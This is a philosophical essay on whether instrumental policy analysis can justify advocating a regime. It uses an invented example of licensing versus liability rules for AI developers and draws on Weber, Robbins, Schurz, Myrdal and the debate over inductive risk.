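# Can instrumental policy analysis alone justify advocating a governance regime?

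## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

Instrumental analysis is the study of which means achieve a given end, how well, and with what other effects. Economists, lawyers and policy researchers do a great deal of it, partly because an analyst seems able to show a government how best to reach a goal it already has without judging whether the goal is worth reaching. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises defended laissez-faire in roughly this way, and a researcher who studies the risks of artificial intelligence might defend a set of AI rules in the same way. The question is how much such analysis can justify. It might support a recommendation free of value judgements, or even a public campaign for a law by someone who does not share the law's goals.

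Suppose a legislature wants both few serious AI accidents and cheap AI services. It asks a researcher to compare three regimes. Under licensing, a developer must get a permit from a new agency before it releases a powerful system, and the agency can refuse. Under liability, anyone may release a system, but a developer whose system does serious harm must pay the victims. Under the third regime, the legislature passes no new rule and relies on existing law. The researcher forecasts ten serious accidents over the coming decade with no new rule, six under liability and three under licensing. She expects prices to stay the same with no new rule, and to rise by 5 per cent under liability and 20 per cent under licensing. (The figures are invented.) She reports that licensing serves the legislature's ends best and tells it to adopt licensing.

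These ends are the legislature's. The researcher does not care what AI services cost. She would like fewer accidents, as most people would, but her advice does not appeal to that preference. Then an association of developers opposes the licensing bill, and the researcher begins to write newspaper articles, speak at public meetings and collect signatures in its favour. When a critic asks what entitles her to do this, she repeats her earlier answer that licensing is the best way for the legislature to get what it wants.

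### The terms

A held end is one that some person or group pursues, whether or not it is worth pursuing. The legislature's desire for cheap AI services is a fact about the legislature that one could check by reading its resolutions or asking its members. A governance regime is a set of binding rules and the bodies that make and enforce them. Licensing in the example therefore includes the rule that developers need a permit, the agency, its inspectors and the courts that hear appeals.

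A recommendation is value-free if it rests on no fundamental value judgement of the speaker's own, apart from values internal to inquiry, such as accuracy. Without that exception the question would be trivial, since anyone who does research thinks it better to get things right. The philosopher of science Gerhard Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024), calls a value statement derived if it can be inferred from other value statements by reasoning from ends to means, and fundamental if it can't. "Licensing is good" is a derived judgement for a legislator who wants few accidents, while "human life is worth protecting" is a fundamental one for most people. Schurz prefers to call an ideal of this kind "value neutrality", and keeps "value freedom" for the cruder demand that science contain no value statements.

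Schurz holds that scientists may pass on value statements to the people they advise if they state them hypothetically, in the form "if you accept this end, you should take this means." He works out formal schemas for such inferences, but a case from the Covid-19 pandemic illustrates the idea. In December 2020 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, declared a hard lockdown absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view. Schurz objects that no set of scientific findings could show this, and that the academy had not weighed the costs of a lockdown against its benefits. A year later the academy described two options, a rigid lockdown for everyone and contact restrictions for the unvaccinated only. Schurz thinks this much better. A citizen who weighed freedom against health differently could now reject the academy's preferred option without denying any of its science.

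Recommending an option means telling someone they should take it. Advocating a policy means working publicly to get it adopted, even against opposition. The researcher recommended licensing when she submitted her report, and she advocated it when she argued for it in the newspapers. She could have done neither and given the legislators only a list of forecasts.

### Hume's gap

The oldest difficulty comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morals move without warning from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, and he wanted them to explain how the second kind could follow from the first. Philosophers have since turned this complaint into a principle. As Mongin (2008) puts it in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, no one can validly deduce an ought-statement from premises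 that are all is-statements.

The principle that is-statements alone cannot imply an ought-statement does not hold in reverse, as Mongin points out. For example, "she ought to repay the loan" implies that she is able to. The principle also allows arguments that combine the two kinds of statement. An economist can take as a premise that governments should maintain full employment, and reason from it using facts about labour markets, without making a logical error.

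In the example, the forecast of three accidents under licensing and ten with no new rule does not entail that anybody ought to do anything. The researcher adds that the legislature *wants* to keep accidents low, which is another is-statement, even though it describes a want. She would have an ought-premise if she added instead that the legislature *ought* to keep accidents low, but that premise would not come from her data.

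### Weber, Robbins and Hempel on means and ends

In 1904 the German sociologist Max Weber and two colleagues took over a journal of social science and social policy that was presented as purely scientific but also printed criticism of legislation and proposals for more of it. To explain how it could do both, Weber (1904), in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, listed what a scientist can establish about an end that someone else has chosen. The scientist can find out which means suit the end and how likely they are to work. If none would work, the end is pointless to pursue for the time being, so studying the means is an indirect way to criticize the end. The scientist can also trace side effects, and so work out what else of value people would sacrifice to reach the end. Finally, the scientist can test whether someone's ends are consistent and identify the ultimate standards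 from which those ends derive.

The list does not include weighing the drawbacks or making the choice, which belong to the person who acts. Weber wrote that "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do," though it can tell him what he can do and, sometimes, what he really wants. By this account, the researcher may tell the legislators that licensing would prevent seven accidents and raise prices by a fifth, but they decide whether to accept that trade-off. She would be no more scientific if she steered them to liability because it lies between the other two options. Weber rejected the idea that a middle course is any truer than the extremes.

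Weber (1917) returned to the matter in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, where he observed that the statement "x is the only means to y" is just the causal statement "y is an effect of x" turned around. This is the main reason for thinking that claims about means are factual. But he set strict conditions for calling one means the "technically most correct" without ambiguity. The end and the social setting must be fixed, and the available means must be identical in every respect that anyone values except how certain, quick and productive they are.

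Weber was also wary of agreed ends. A group may take it as settled that the propertied class will pay for a larger army, and discuss only how to bring this about. He allowed that such a discussion can be strictly empirical, but he objected to calling the agreed goal a "fact". He added that people who argue over means usually discover that they had each understood the goal differently. In the 1904 essay he had named factory inspection and poor relief among the many questions on which everyone seems to want the same thing. He thought this apparent agreement disappears once the argument moves to wider questions of social policy, where the standards themselves are in dispute.

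Weber's best illustration is the syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Someone might show him that his strike will fail and will even harm the workers by provoking a backlash. Weber says this proves nothing against him if he strikes to keep faith with his convictions, because success was never his aim.

Lionel Robbins, professor of economics at the London School of Economics, applied these ideas to his own subject. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) wrote, "Economics is neutral as between ends." He gave the example of a tariff on wheat. If the aim of policy is to satisfy consumers' demands as fully as possible, an economist can call the tariff uneconomical because it obstructs that aim. If the aim is to secure the food supply in case of war, the economist cannot call it uneconomical merely because it makes consumers poorer, but would have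 to show that it secures the food supply at a needless sacrifice.

Robbins thought that this left economists plenty to do. They can show that two ends are incompatible. He believed, for example, that stable prices and stable exchange rates are incompatible when conditions change at different speeds in different countries. Economists can also settle disagreements about means. Robbins imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. It would never agree on the ethics of usury, but it might produce a unanimous report on the effects of state regulation of the discount rate, or at least a majority report with Lenin dissenting.

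Mongin finds two arguments in Robbins. One is Weber's, that it is both possible and desirable to study the means to an end without judging the end. The other is Hume's point about logic. Mongin denies that either supports Robbins's conclusion that economics must contain no ethics at all. A defender of instrumental advice needs only the weaker claim that an analyst can take an end as given and study how to reach it.

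Robbins accepted that economists could speak about values. He remarked that botany is not aesthetics, yet botanists may have opinions about the layout of gardens. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, summarizes his view as allowing economists to pronounce on ethical questions, but not in their capacity as scientists. David Colander goes further in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, where he reads Robbins as holding that applied policy work, which Robbins called political economy, should and must include value judgements. If Colander is right, Robbins kept values out of economic science but did not think policy advice could do without them.

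In *Science and Human Values* (1960), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguished instrumental from categorical value judgements, and many later writers use his terms. An instrumental judgement rates an action as a means to a stated goal, while a categorical judgement rates something as good or bad without reference to any further goal. "Licensing is a good way to keep accidents down" is instrumental, and "accidents ought to be kept down" is categorical. "Licensing is a good regime" could be either, which is one reason disputes over policy advice go wrong so easily. Franco, writing on the history of the debate about values in science, lists Hempel with Herbert Feigl and Ernest Nagel among the philosophers for whom instrumental judgements, relative to ends already adopted, are empirical. This does not extend to categorical judgements. *A ciência e os valores humanos* (Cupani, 2004)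 summarises Hempel as holding that scientific statements neither presuppose nor imply value judgements.

### The five-step argument

We can combine these pieces into an argument that instrumental analysis alone justifies advocating a regime. Let M be the regime and E the end.

1. That M best achieves E is a fact.
2. The people addressed hold E.
3. So they ought to adopt M.
4. One can recommend M on this ground without valuing E.
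5. What licenses recommending M also licenses advocating it as a rule binding everyone.

For the researcher, M is licensing and E is few serious accidents together with cheap services. She relies on her forecasts to claim that licensing would achieve E better than liability or no new rule. Her claim that the people she addresses want E is also meant as a statement of fact, but whom it covers depends on her audience. In her report she addresses the legislators, who told her what they want, while in a newspaper she addresses anyone who reads it.

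The word "ought" first appears in step 3, so Hume's gap lies there. A defender might say that wanting an end is enough to give a person reason to take the means. A more cautious defender might say that "ought" here expresses only Hempel's instrumental judgement, so that step 3 is just a claim about what would get the legislators what they want. The cautious reading is closer to Weber, who denied that people could learn from an empirical science what they should do in any stronger sense.

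Step 4 concerns the speaker rather than the audience. It is modelled on ordinary expert help, such as a travel agent telling a customer the quickest way to a town that the agent would never care to visit. Step 5 moves from advice that a client may decline to a rule that everyone must obey, including the developers who oppose licensing and any citizen who wants neither of the legislature's ends. Someone who rejects step 5 can still accept the rest of the argument and hold that the researcher's report to the legislature was value-free but her campaign was not.

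### What needs justifying

In the question, "justify" can apply to the regime, the recommendation or the advocacy. Justifying the regime means showing that there is good enough reason to bind people by its rules. Justifying the recommendation means showing that the researcher had good grounds for telling this audience to choose this option. Justifying the advocacy means defending the researcher's conduct in campaigning.

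One of these can hold when another fails. Licensing might be the right regime even if the researcher was not justified in recommending it, because her forecasts were lucky guesses. If the legislature's real end were to keep an unpopular minority out of the AI industry, she might tell it accurately, and with excellent evidence, which licensing scheme would do this best, but that would not make the scheme more defensible. And even if licensing were a good regime and her report were careful, she might still be wrong to campaign for it if she had promised the legislature to stay neutral or if she hid the expected rise in prices from her readers.

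Weber already treated the speaker's role as a separate question. He thought that a professor should keep personal valuations out of the lecture hall, where students cannot answer back, but might champion them in the press and at public meetings like any other citizen. A speaker can push a preference hard by seeming only to let the facts speak for themselves. Weber considered this quite legitimate in parliamentary and electoral speeches, given their purpose, but called it the most abhorrent abuse of all when a university lecturer did it.

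## Whether "the best means" is a statement of fact

The five-step argument starts by treating the claim that M best achieves E as a plain fact. Weber's reason for treating claims about means as factual applied to statements of the form "x is the only means to y", which anyone can test by looking for another way to get y. But advisers seldom find only one way to get something. They compare several and call one the best, and it is much less clear that calling it the best states a fact.

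### Sufficient, necessary and optimal means

Schurz distinguishes three senses in which M can be a means to E. M is sufficient if doing M brings E about. M is necessary if every action that brings E about includes M. M is optimal if it has the greatest overall utility of all the ways to reach E, counting side effects. His example is a room that needs fresh air. Breaking through the wall is sufficient, making some opening to the outside is necessary, and opening a window is optimal because it lets in air without damaging the wall.

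If M is merely sufficient for E, nothing follows about whether someone who wants E should do M. Smashing a window with a sledgehammer would let in fresh air, but someone who wants fresh air could open the window instead. Similarly, a campaigner who shows only that licensing would reduce accidents has not yet given anyone who wants fewer accidents a reason to prefer licensing to other ways of reducing them.

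Necessary means are easier to reason about. Schurz's schema for them has two lines:

- Premise: under the given conditions, M is a necessary means to E, and M has side effects S.
- Conclusion: if someone accepts E as a fundamental value, so that for them the benefit of E outweighs the costs of S, then M is a derived value for them.

The premise is an ordinary empirical claim. Schurz writes its core as □(E → M), where the box stands for practical necessity. This means that, given the conditions people cannot in practice change, they will not get E without M. The conclusion is OE → OM, where O means "it is valuable that" or "it is obligatory that". The scientist never asserts OE. An equally valid inference could add OE as a second premise and conclude OM, but the scientist would then be relying on a value that no research had established. Schurz asks anyone who uses this second form to mark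 OE as an assumption and keep it separate from the factual premise.

The words about side effects in the conclusion are strictly redundant. If M always brings S with it, nobody can have E without S, so anyone who accepts E all things considered has already accepted S. Schurz keeps the words because most people judge E by itself and might change their minds if they heard about S. Keeping a promise, for instance, is valuable in itself but would be bad overall if it required sacrificing a human life.

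Optimal means give more trouble. Schurz begins with a simple schema that has "M is an optimal means to E" as its factual premise. He then corrects himself. To call one of several means optimal is, strictly speaking, to evaluate it, and so the claim belongs in the "if" clause:

- Premise: M1 to Mn are the practically possible means to E, and each of them has its own side effects.
- Conclusion: if (a) someone accepts E as a fundamental value, and (b) assumes a cost-benefit assessment on which Mk has the greatest overall utility of M1 to Mn, so that the benefit of E outweighs the costs of Mk's side effects, then Mk is a derived value for them.

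In symbols, the premise is □(E → (M1 ∨ … ∨ Mn)), which means that whoever wants E must take one of the listed means. The conclusion is (OE ∧ (O(M1 ∨ … ∨ Mn) → OMk)) → OMk. Anyone who accepts E has to accept that somebody should take one of the means. To get from there to Mk, we need the inner conditional, "if one of them should be taken, it should be Mk", which is clause (b).

The factual premise supplies only the list of options. Side effects don't appear in the symbols because they inform whoever makes the assessment in (b). Schurz is one of the firmest living defenders of value-neutral advice, yet by his own account "M is the best means to E" is not a factual statement until someone has supplied an assessment.

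### What an averted accident is worth

To see what clause (b) involves, suppose the researcher revises her study to express the costs in money. She now forecasts that over the decade licensing would avert eight serious accidents and cost the country 6 billion dollars, liability would avert five and cost 2 billion, and having no new rule would avert none and cost nothing. These figures are again imaginary. Every legislator accepts the forecasts and wants both fewer accidents and lower costs.

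To rank the regimes, someone has to say how much averting one accident is worth. If that amount is w billion dollars, the net value in billions is 8w − 6 for licensing, 5w − 2 for liability, and zero for no new rule. Liability beats no new rule if 5w > 2, or w > 0.4. Licensing beats liability if 8w − 6 > 5w − 2, or w > 4/3 (about 1.33). So no new rule is best when w is below 0.4, liability when it is between 0.4 and about 1.33, and licensing when it is higher.

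| Worth of averting one accident | Licensing | Liability | No new rule | Best regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | −3.6 | −0.5 | 0 | No new rule |
| 1 billion | 2 | 3 | 0 | Liability |
| 2 billion | 10 | 8 | 0 | Licensing |

Three legislators with these three values of w share both ends and agree on every forecast, but they disagree about which regime is best. The researcher cannot correct any of them, because none has made a mistake.

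She can easily mislead them, though, by quoting only the average cost. Licensing costs 0.75 billion for each accident it averts, which may seem a bargain to a legislator who would pay 1 billion to avert one. Licensing is better for him than no new rule, but liability is better still. Liability would avert five of the eight accidents that licensing averts. Averting the other three costs another 4 billion and is worth only 3 billion to him.

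Some comparisons don't depend on w at all. If a fourth regime averted four accidents for 3 billion, it would do less than liability and cost more, so nobody who held both ends should choose it. A lighter form of licensing that averted six accidents for 4 billion is a subtler case. It averts more than liability and costs less than full licensing, so neither beats it on both counts. Yet it overtakes liability only when w is above 2, and by then full licensing is already ahead of it. The researcher can strike it off the list too, as long as each averted accident is worth the same as the last. She can also publish the thresholds. "Anyone who would pay more than 1.33 billion to avert an accident should prefer licensing" is a hypothetical value statement, and it holds on her forecasts whatever she would pay herself. (Her forecasts could be wrong, and the cost of acting on a wrong one is a separate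 difficulty.)

A defender of step 1 could reply that if the legislature had resolved to pay 1 billion dollars to avert a serious accident, w would be a fact about the legislature, like its other ends. "Liability best serves the legislature's ends, at the legislature's own rate of exchange" would then be a statement of fact. This is right, but it makes step 1 depend on a number that few legislatures state. A resolution in favour of few accidents and cheap services does not include such a number, and members who voted for it together may have different numbers in mind.

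Analysts often avoid needing the missing number by fixing a target. Suppose the researcher asks which regime averts at least six accidents most cheaply. Only licensing averts that many, so it looks like a necessary means. If she asks instead which regime averts the most accidents for no more than 3 billion, the answer is liability. Both answers are facts about the three regimes, but whoever chose the question made the trade-off between accidents and cost. If the legislature chose it, the researcher remains neutral. If the legislature asked only for "few" accidents and she turned this into "at least six", the weighting is hers and does not appear in her report.

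### The lockdown statements

When the Leopoldina called a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary" in December 2020, it too was making a claim about necessary means, but a means can only be necessary for some goal. If the academy had written that a lockdown was necessary to bring infections below a certain level by a certain date, readers could have asked whether reaching that level was worth a winter of closures.

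Schurz points out that people weighed health against freedom very differently. Some were willing to give up sport, culture and company for months for a statistical gain in health, while others found this out of all proportion. He therefore wants advisers in a divided society to assess the advantages and disadvantages separately under weightings that match each main group's political position, and to present the results as alternatives.

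He holds that the academy met this demand with the two options it presented in November 2021. That seems generous, since the academy still preferred the rigid lockdown for everyone and gave its statement a title that translates as "Clear and consistent measures – immediately!" To use Schurz's own schema, a citizen would need to know how much additional illness the milder option would allow, how much freedom it would preserve, and roughly how she would have to weigh the two for it to be the better choice. By listing two options and stating its preference, the academy acknowledged that she may disagree, which is an improvement on 2020, but it left out the information she would need to judge that preference. The researcher would be doing the same if she listed her three regimes with licensing at the top and left out the thresholds.

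### Whether people value only the ends

We have so far assumed that the legislators care about accidents and money, and about regimes only for their effects on these. Streeten (1950) discussed this assumption in *Economics and Value Judgments* under the heading "The neutrality of means". If people also care about the means, an analyst who knows only their ends does not know everything they value.

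The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal made this point in *Ends and Means in Political Economy* (1958, first written in Swedish in 1931). Economists divided a process into an initial situation, alternative means and a hypothetical end, hoping to confine all value judgements to the end. Myrdal argued that they needed a third category, by-effects, for the effects of a means other than the end, some of which people welcome and some of which they dread. *Monetary Policy and Value Judgments* (Barbaroux and Bellet, 2014) quotes his conclusion that "every combination of end, means, and by-effects" becomes a value premise. On this view people choose between whole packages, such as eight averted accidents together with a bill for 6 billion and an agency that can refuse permits, rather than picking an end and leaving the rest to an expert.

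This gives the analyst much more work. Barbaroux and Bellet point out that an economist who follows Myrdal has to compare a great many such packages, and that different groups will favour different ones unless their interests coincide, which is rare. Myrdal returned to the problem in *An American Dilemma* (1944), his study of race relations in the United States. One of his rules for choosing value premises there is that they must be consistent. He adds that an investigator must sometimes work out and define a balance between them, since progress may mean sacrificing stability and order. This balance is w again. Myrdal's rule seems to leave it to the investigator, whereas Schurz would ask the user for it.

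Myrdal went much further in his later work, as Caldas and Neves describe in *The meaning of objectivity*. In 1930 he thought that economists could remove hidden valuations from their theories and keep a body of neutral knowledge. Anyone could then add value premises to that knowledge to reach a policy. By 1969 he called this view "naïve empiricism". He argued that nobody can observe facts without first asking a question, and that our questions express our interests, which are valuations. If he was right, even the forecast of eight averted accidents is not neutral.

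This goes too far. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), replies that an economist can investigate income inequality in France without thinking the French distribution good or bad. Finding a subject interesting means judging it worth studying, and that judgment hardly affects what one finds. Schurz answers similarly. A pharmaceutical company may pay for a comparison of antidepressants because it sells them, but once the researchers have a precise question, the best method for answering it does not depend on sales.

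The answer is sound, but it limits what "best" can mean. The study of antidepressants can show which drug is the best of those compared, but not whether psychotherapy would be better than any of them. Likewise, our researcher can rank only the regimes on her list. If compulsory insurance would avert nine accidents for 3 billion, it beats licensing, liability and no new rule at every w above a third of a billion, but she won't discover this if nobody asked her to assess it. Schurz's premise covers the "practically possible" means, and sometimes a regime is impossible because legislators would refuse to consider it, not because of engineering or law. Their values have then already shaped the premise that was supposed to be purely factual.

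### Ends that change once people see the means

The American philosopher John Dewey objected to the idea that people settle their ends before they think about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that, on his view, we test a value judgement by living in accordance with it, and revise it when the consequences turn out badly. To show what goes wrong when people don't do this, he used a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb. After a house burns down with pigs inside, people touch the scorched pigs, lick their fingers and discover roast pork. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they put pigs in a house and burn it down.

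If the value of roast pork were fixed in advance, and a means had only to produce it, we could not say what was wrong with burning down a house to get it. Schurz can explain part of what is wrong, because burning down the house is sufficient for roast pork but not optimal, just like breaking through the wall to air a room. Dewey also had in mind that someone who learns that getting roast pork means losing a house may stop wanting it. Similarly, a legislator who asked for "few" accidents may decide that averting five is enough after hearing that the last three cost 4 billion to avert.

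Schurz can accept this, since his schemas require a person to accept an end together with everything that comes with it. But it is a problem for the order of the five-step argument, in which the analyst finds the best means to E in step 1 and observes in step 2 that people hold E. People may change their end after reading her report, so she would have to ask them again.

Mongin's own objection to the distinction between ends and means is more technical. He grants that an archaeologist can take the ends of ancient toolmakers as given and study how they pursued them, but he thinks economists mostly have no use for this kind of reasoning, because they work with preferences over complete states of affairs. If M is the better means to E, and M′ is the better means to another end, E′, we can express this as preferences by ranking (E, M) above (E, M′), and (E′, M′) above (E′, M). But someone with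 preferences can also compare (E, M) with (E′, M′), which differ in both end and means. Instrumental reasoning holds the end fixed, so it does not allow this comparison. The legislature needs it, because it has to choose between averting eight accidents for 6 billion and averting five for 2 billion.

Mongin's example of an apparently given end comes from monetary policy. Monetarists wanted central banks to follow a rule for the growth of the money supply, and they discussed how a bank might stick to it, for instance by announcing it publicly and not targeting interest rates at the same time. This instrumental analysis was a small part of their work. They mostly defended the rule itself, by weighing the lasting damage from inflation against brief gains in employment. Someone who read only the technical papers could have mistaken the rule for an end given to economists from outside.

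This objection, however, has less force against Schurz than against Weber and Robbins, because the cost-benefit assessment in clause (b) is already a ranking of complete packages. Schurz in effect builds Mongin's preferences into the schema, and he keeps the analyst neutral by having someone else supply them.

The words analysts use to report outcomes can also contain value judgments. Mongin notes that "poverty" both describes a condition and condemns it. One economist may say that people with enough food, basic schooling and health care are not poor, while another may say that they are poor if they can afford nothing else. Their apparent disagreement about a fact comes from differing over how bad such a life is. "Serious accident" seems to be a similar term. If an AI system exposes the medical records of a million people but injures nobody, the researcher's forecast will depend on whether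 she counts this as a serious accident. Schurz holds that with good will we can always separate the description from the evaluation. The researcher could define a serious accident as one that kills at least ten people or destroys property worth at least 100 million dollars, and anyone could then check her count. The legislators would still have to ask whether these were the accidents they had wanted to prevent.

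### Caring about how one is ruled

The objection that people value means is especially strong for governance regimes, because they give some people power over others. Licensing gives power to officials, and liability gives it to judges. A developer might object to a licensing agency's discretion even if the agency never used it badly. A citizen might object that liability leaves enforcement to people who can afford lawyers.

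Suppose two versions of licensing have the same forecast accidents and costs. In one, a minister appoints the head of the agency, who refuses permits without giving reasons. In the other, the legislature appoints the head, and the agency publishes its reasons and must answer appeals. Few people would be indifferent between them, but a calculation that counts only accidents and money ranks them equal. Anyone who wants to be able to contest the decisions that bind them has a reason to prefer the second version, and the calculation leaves that reason out.

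Schurz replies that the analyst can list such things as side effects. His formula for them, □(M → S), covers whatever M necessarily brings with it, which can include who holds power as well as later events. In the example, let d be the amount, in billions, that someone would pay to avoid the agency's discretion. Licensing is now worth 8w − 6 − d to that person, and it beats liability only if w is above (4 + d)/3. Suppose two people would each pay 1.5 billion to avert an accident. The one who doesn't mind the discretion should prefer licensing, by 6 to 5.5, while the one who would pay 2 billion to avoid it should prefer liability, by 5.5 to 4. The researcher can tell them both this without taking a view on official discretion herself. Someone who thinks that nobody should ever need permission to publish software will not give an amount for d, but she can still tell him which regime is best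 if he rules out licensing.

So the reply works logically, because whatever people turn out to value can go into the "if" clause. But in practice, the researcher cannot list every effect of a regime, so she has to choose which to include. She can ask the legislators what matters to them, but if Dewey is right, they will discover some of their concerns only after seeing the list. She must then guess what they would care about, and is likely to think first of what she cares about herself.

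The reply also changes the claim it was meant to defend. Once the "if" clause includes weights for accidents, discretion and everything else people care about, the researcher is claiming that licensing is the best regime overall for anyone with those values, of which E is only one. This can still be a statement of fact, but it differs from the claim in step 1, that licensing best achieves E, and it is much harder to explain in a newspaper article.

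### Scoring AI bills on declared values

Carvão, Adler and colleagues faced these choices when they built a tool for comparing AI policies, described in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). Their software scores how strongly the text of a bill emphasises safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They conclude that policy analysis can't be value-neutral. Someone has to decide what to measure, how to weight it and which method to use. They cut an earlier list of ten attributes to five, leaving out labour and copyright among others. They made testing and evaluation 25 per cent of the score for safety and security, and protection for whistleblowers 10 per cent. Their method scores the words of a statute, not what happens when officials enforce it.

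One of the 24 experts they interviewed said that industrial policy is a tool, while safety, national security, antitrust and civil rights are goals. The team kept the attribute but renamed it "Industrial Policy (Economic Resilience)" to show which goal they meant. The new name helps, but it won't suit every user, because one legislator may want domestic chip factories to make the economy resilient while another may simply want the country to have them.

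Carvão and colleagues' claim that neutrality is impossible counts against Schurz less than it seems to. They measure what a bill emphasises rather than how effective it is, so they don't test whether any bill is the best means to an end. They also publish their weights and code, and invite users to substitute different weights. This comes close to a hypothetical value statement, such as "if you give testing 25 per cent, the bill gets this score". Schurz never denied that somebody's values must enter an assessment, but he asked that they be the user's. The two approaches differ on this point, because the default weights come from a set of 91 model policies and from expert judgement, so a legislator who looks at the chart without opening the settings is using other people's values.

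The interviews raise a bigger problem for Schurz. The experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. They could say whether an item belonged in a rubric and whether its priority looked wrong, but the team gave up on getting figures from them. The group was small and recruited largely through the team's own contacts, and weights for the wording of bills may be harder to judge than sums of money. Still, most of the experts work on policy for a living. If they cannot put numbers on their priorities, a legislator may not know whether averting an accident is worth $1 billion or $2 billion to her.

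The researcher could ask only whether the legislator would pay more than 1.33 billion, which is an easier question. But the legislator may have no answer to that either. If so, there is no fact about whether licensing or liability better achieves her ends, and a researcher who recommends one anyway has supplied the missing weight herself.

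## Policy advice under uncertainty and the cost of being wrong

The legislators who disagreed about what an averted accident is worth all accepted the researcher's forecasts, but those forecasts could be wrong. If licensing averted three accidents instead of eight, the country would have spent 6 billion dollars on much less safety than it expected. If she underrated licensing and the legislature rejected it, people might die in accidents that licensing would have prevented. Philosophers, following Hempel, call this inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. It is a problem for step 1 of the five-step argument, because a researcher who states that licensing will avert eight accidents must first decide that her evidence is good enough.

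### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The classic argument that this decision requires a value judgement comes from Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
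4. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgements.

To support premise 4, Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with one that a batch of belt buckles is sound. We would want much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people. He also asks how sure the Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bomb needed to be that the first explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

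Rudner's argument applies to any scientist who accepts hypotheses, even a perfectly unbiased one. Myrdal's later objection to neutrality, by contrast, depends on the interests behind scientists' questions.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denies that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job. Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The hypothesis that the whole batch is safe does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, but the evidence could be good enough for the monkeys and not for the children. If she accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, her decision will be unsuitable for one of those uses. A standard strict enough for children would be too strict for the monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that she should report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor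 and the vet each decide whether to use it.

This would suit our researcher, whose forecasts may interest both a legislator voting on a permanent agency and a developer deciding how much insurance to buy. But Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 per cent accepts the hypothesis that it is 95 per cent, so she still has to decide whether her evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Still, he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal.

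Schurz thinks the regress soon stops. Suppose a scientist is 95 per cent sure that the risk of error lies between 4 and 6 per cent. A user can work with the middle figure, or check the decision against both limits. Schurz thinks this choice has little practical effect, and that further levels of uncertainty have none. That seems right for such a narrow range. But if the range is wide enough to include the point at which the best decision changes, the decision may depend on which figure the user picks.

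### When a precaution is worth taking

Schurz uses an earthquake warning to show where that point lies. Seismologists put the probability of a strong earthquake in the next few days at p. Residents who stay home lose nothing if there is no earthquake, but lose a very large amount, L, if there is one. Residents who leave lose a smaller amount, C, either way.

- Expected cost of staying: (1 − p) × 0 + p × L = pL
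- Expected cost of leaving: (1 − p) × C + p × C = C

Leaving is better when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. If p is 5 per cent, anyone who thinks that being at home in an earthquake would be more than 20 times as bad as a temporary evacuation should leave. Schurz wants scientists to say this as well as state the probability, because a probability alone means little to most people. Like his schemas for means and ends, the statement is hypothetical, because the residents judge how much worse one outcome would be than the other.

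He contrasts this with the case of L'Aquila, Italy, where an earthquake killed more than 300 people on 6 April 2009. In October 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to several years in prison because they had given the all-clear. The experts protested that they had said only that a slight increase in tremors was within the normal range. A revised judgment in 2014 acquitted the experts and convicted only the official, who had passed the all-clear on to the media.

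Schurz concludes that experts should not weigh such risks for other people. Even if the probability of a strong earthquake rises only from 0.5 to 1 per cent, a mother with children may reasonably leave while a farmer with livestock stays. He adds that if the experts did give a categorical all-clear, they did what Rudner and Douglas recommend. This is unfair to Rudner, who would have wanted very strong evidence before anyone told the residents they were safe. But an expert who met that standard would still apply one threshold to both the mother and the farmer, just as Jeffrey's scientist would apply one standard to both children and monkeys.

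### Choices made inside the research

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2000) argues that reporting probabilities does not keep values out, because scientists have already taken inductive risks in choosing a method, classifying their data and interpreting the results. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers compare cancer rates in animals that did and did not receive dioxin, and must decide how large a difference to treat as a real effect. A stricter standard reduces false positives, which could lead to needless regulation, but increases false negatives, which could leave people exposed to a poison. Reducing both kinds of error would require a better test, such as one with more animals.

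*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier, 2021) summarises another of her examples, in which someone has to judge whether slides of rat livers show cancer, and some slides are ambiguous. Schurz replies that scientists should mark borderline slides and leave them out of the statistics. More generally, he argues that the risks of error at every stage add up to an overall risk for the final hypothesis, and that users need to know only this overall risk.

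Leaving out borderline slides is not entirely neutral, because it can change a study's conclusion. In an illustration Schurz uses, 25 of 100 rats dosed with dioxin have cancer, compared with 15 of 100 undosed rats. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, which is below the usual threshold of 5 per cent. If two of the 25 cancers are borderline, the same kind of calculation gives about 7.5 per cent when the researchers count those two rats as healthy, and about 6.5 per cent when they leave them out. Both figures are above the threshold. The way researchers treat two slides could therefore determine whether newspapers report that dioxin causes cancer in rats.

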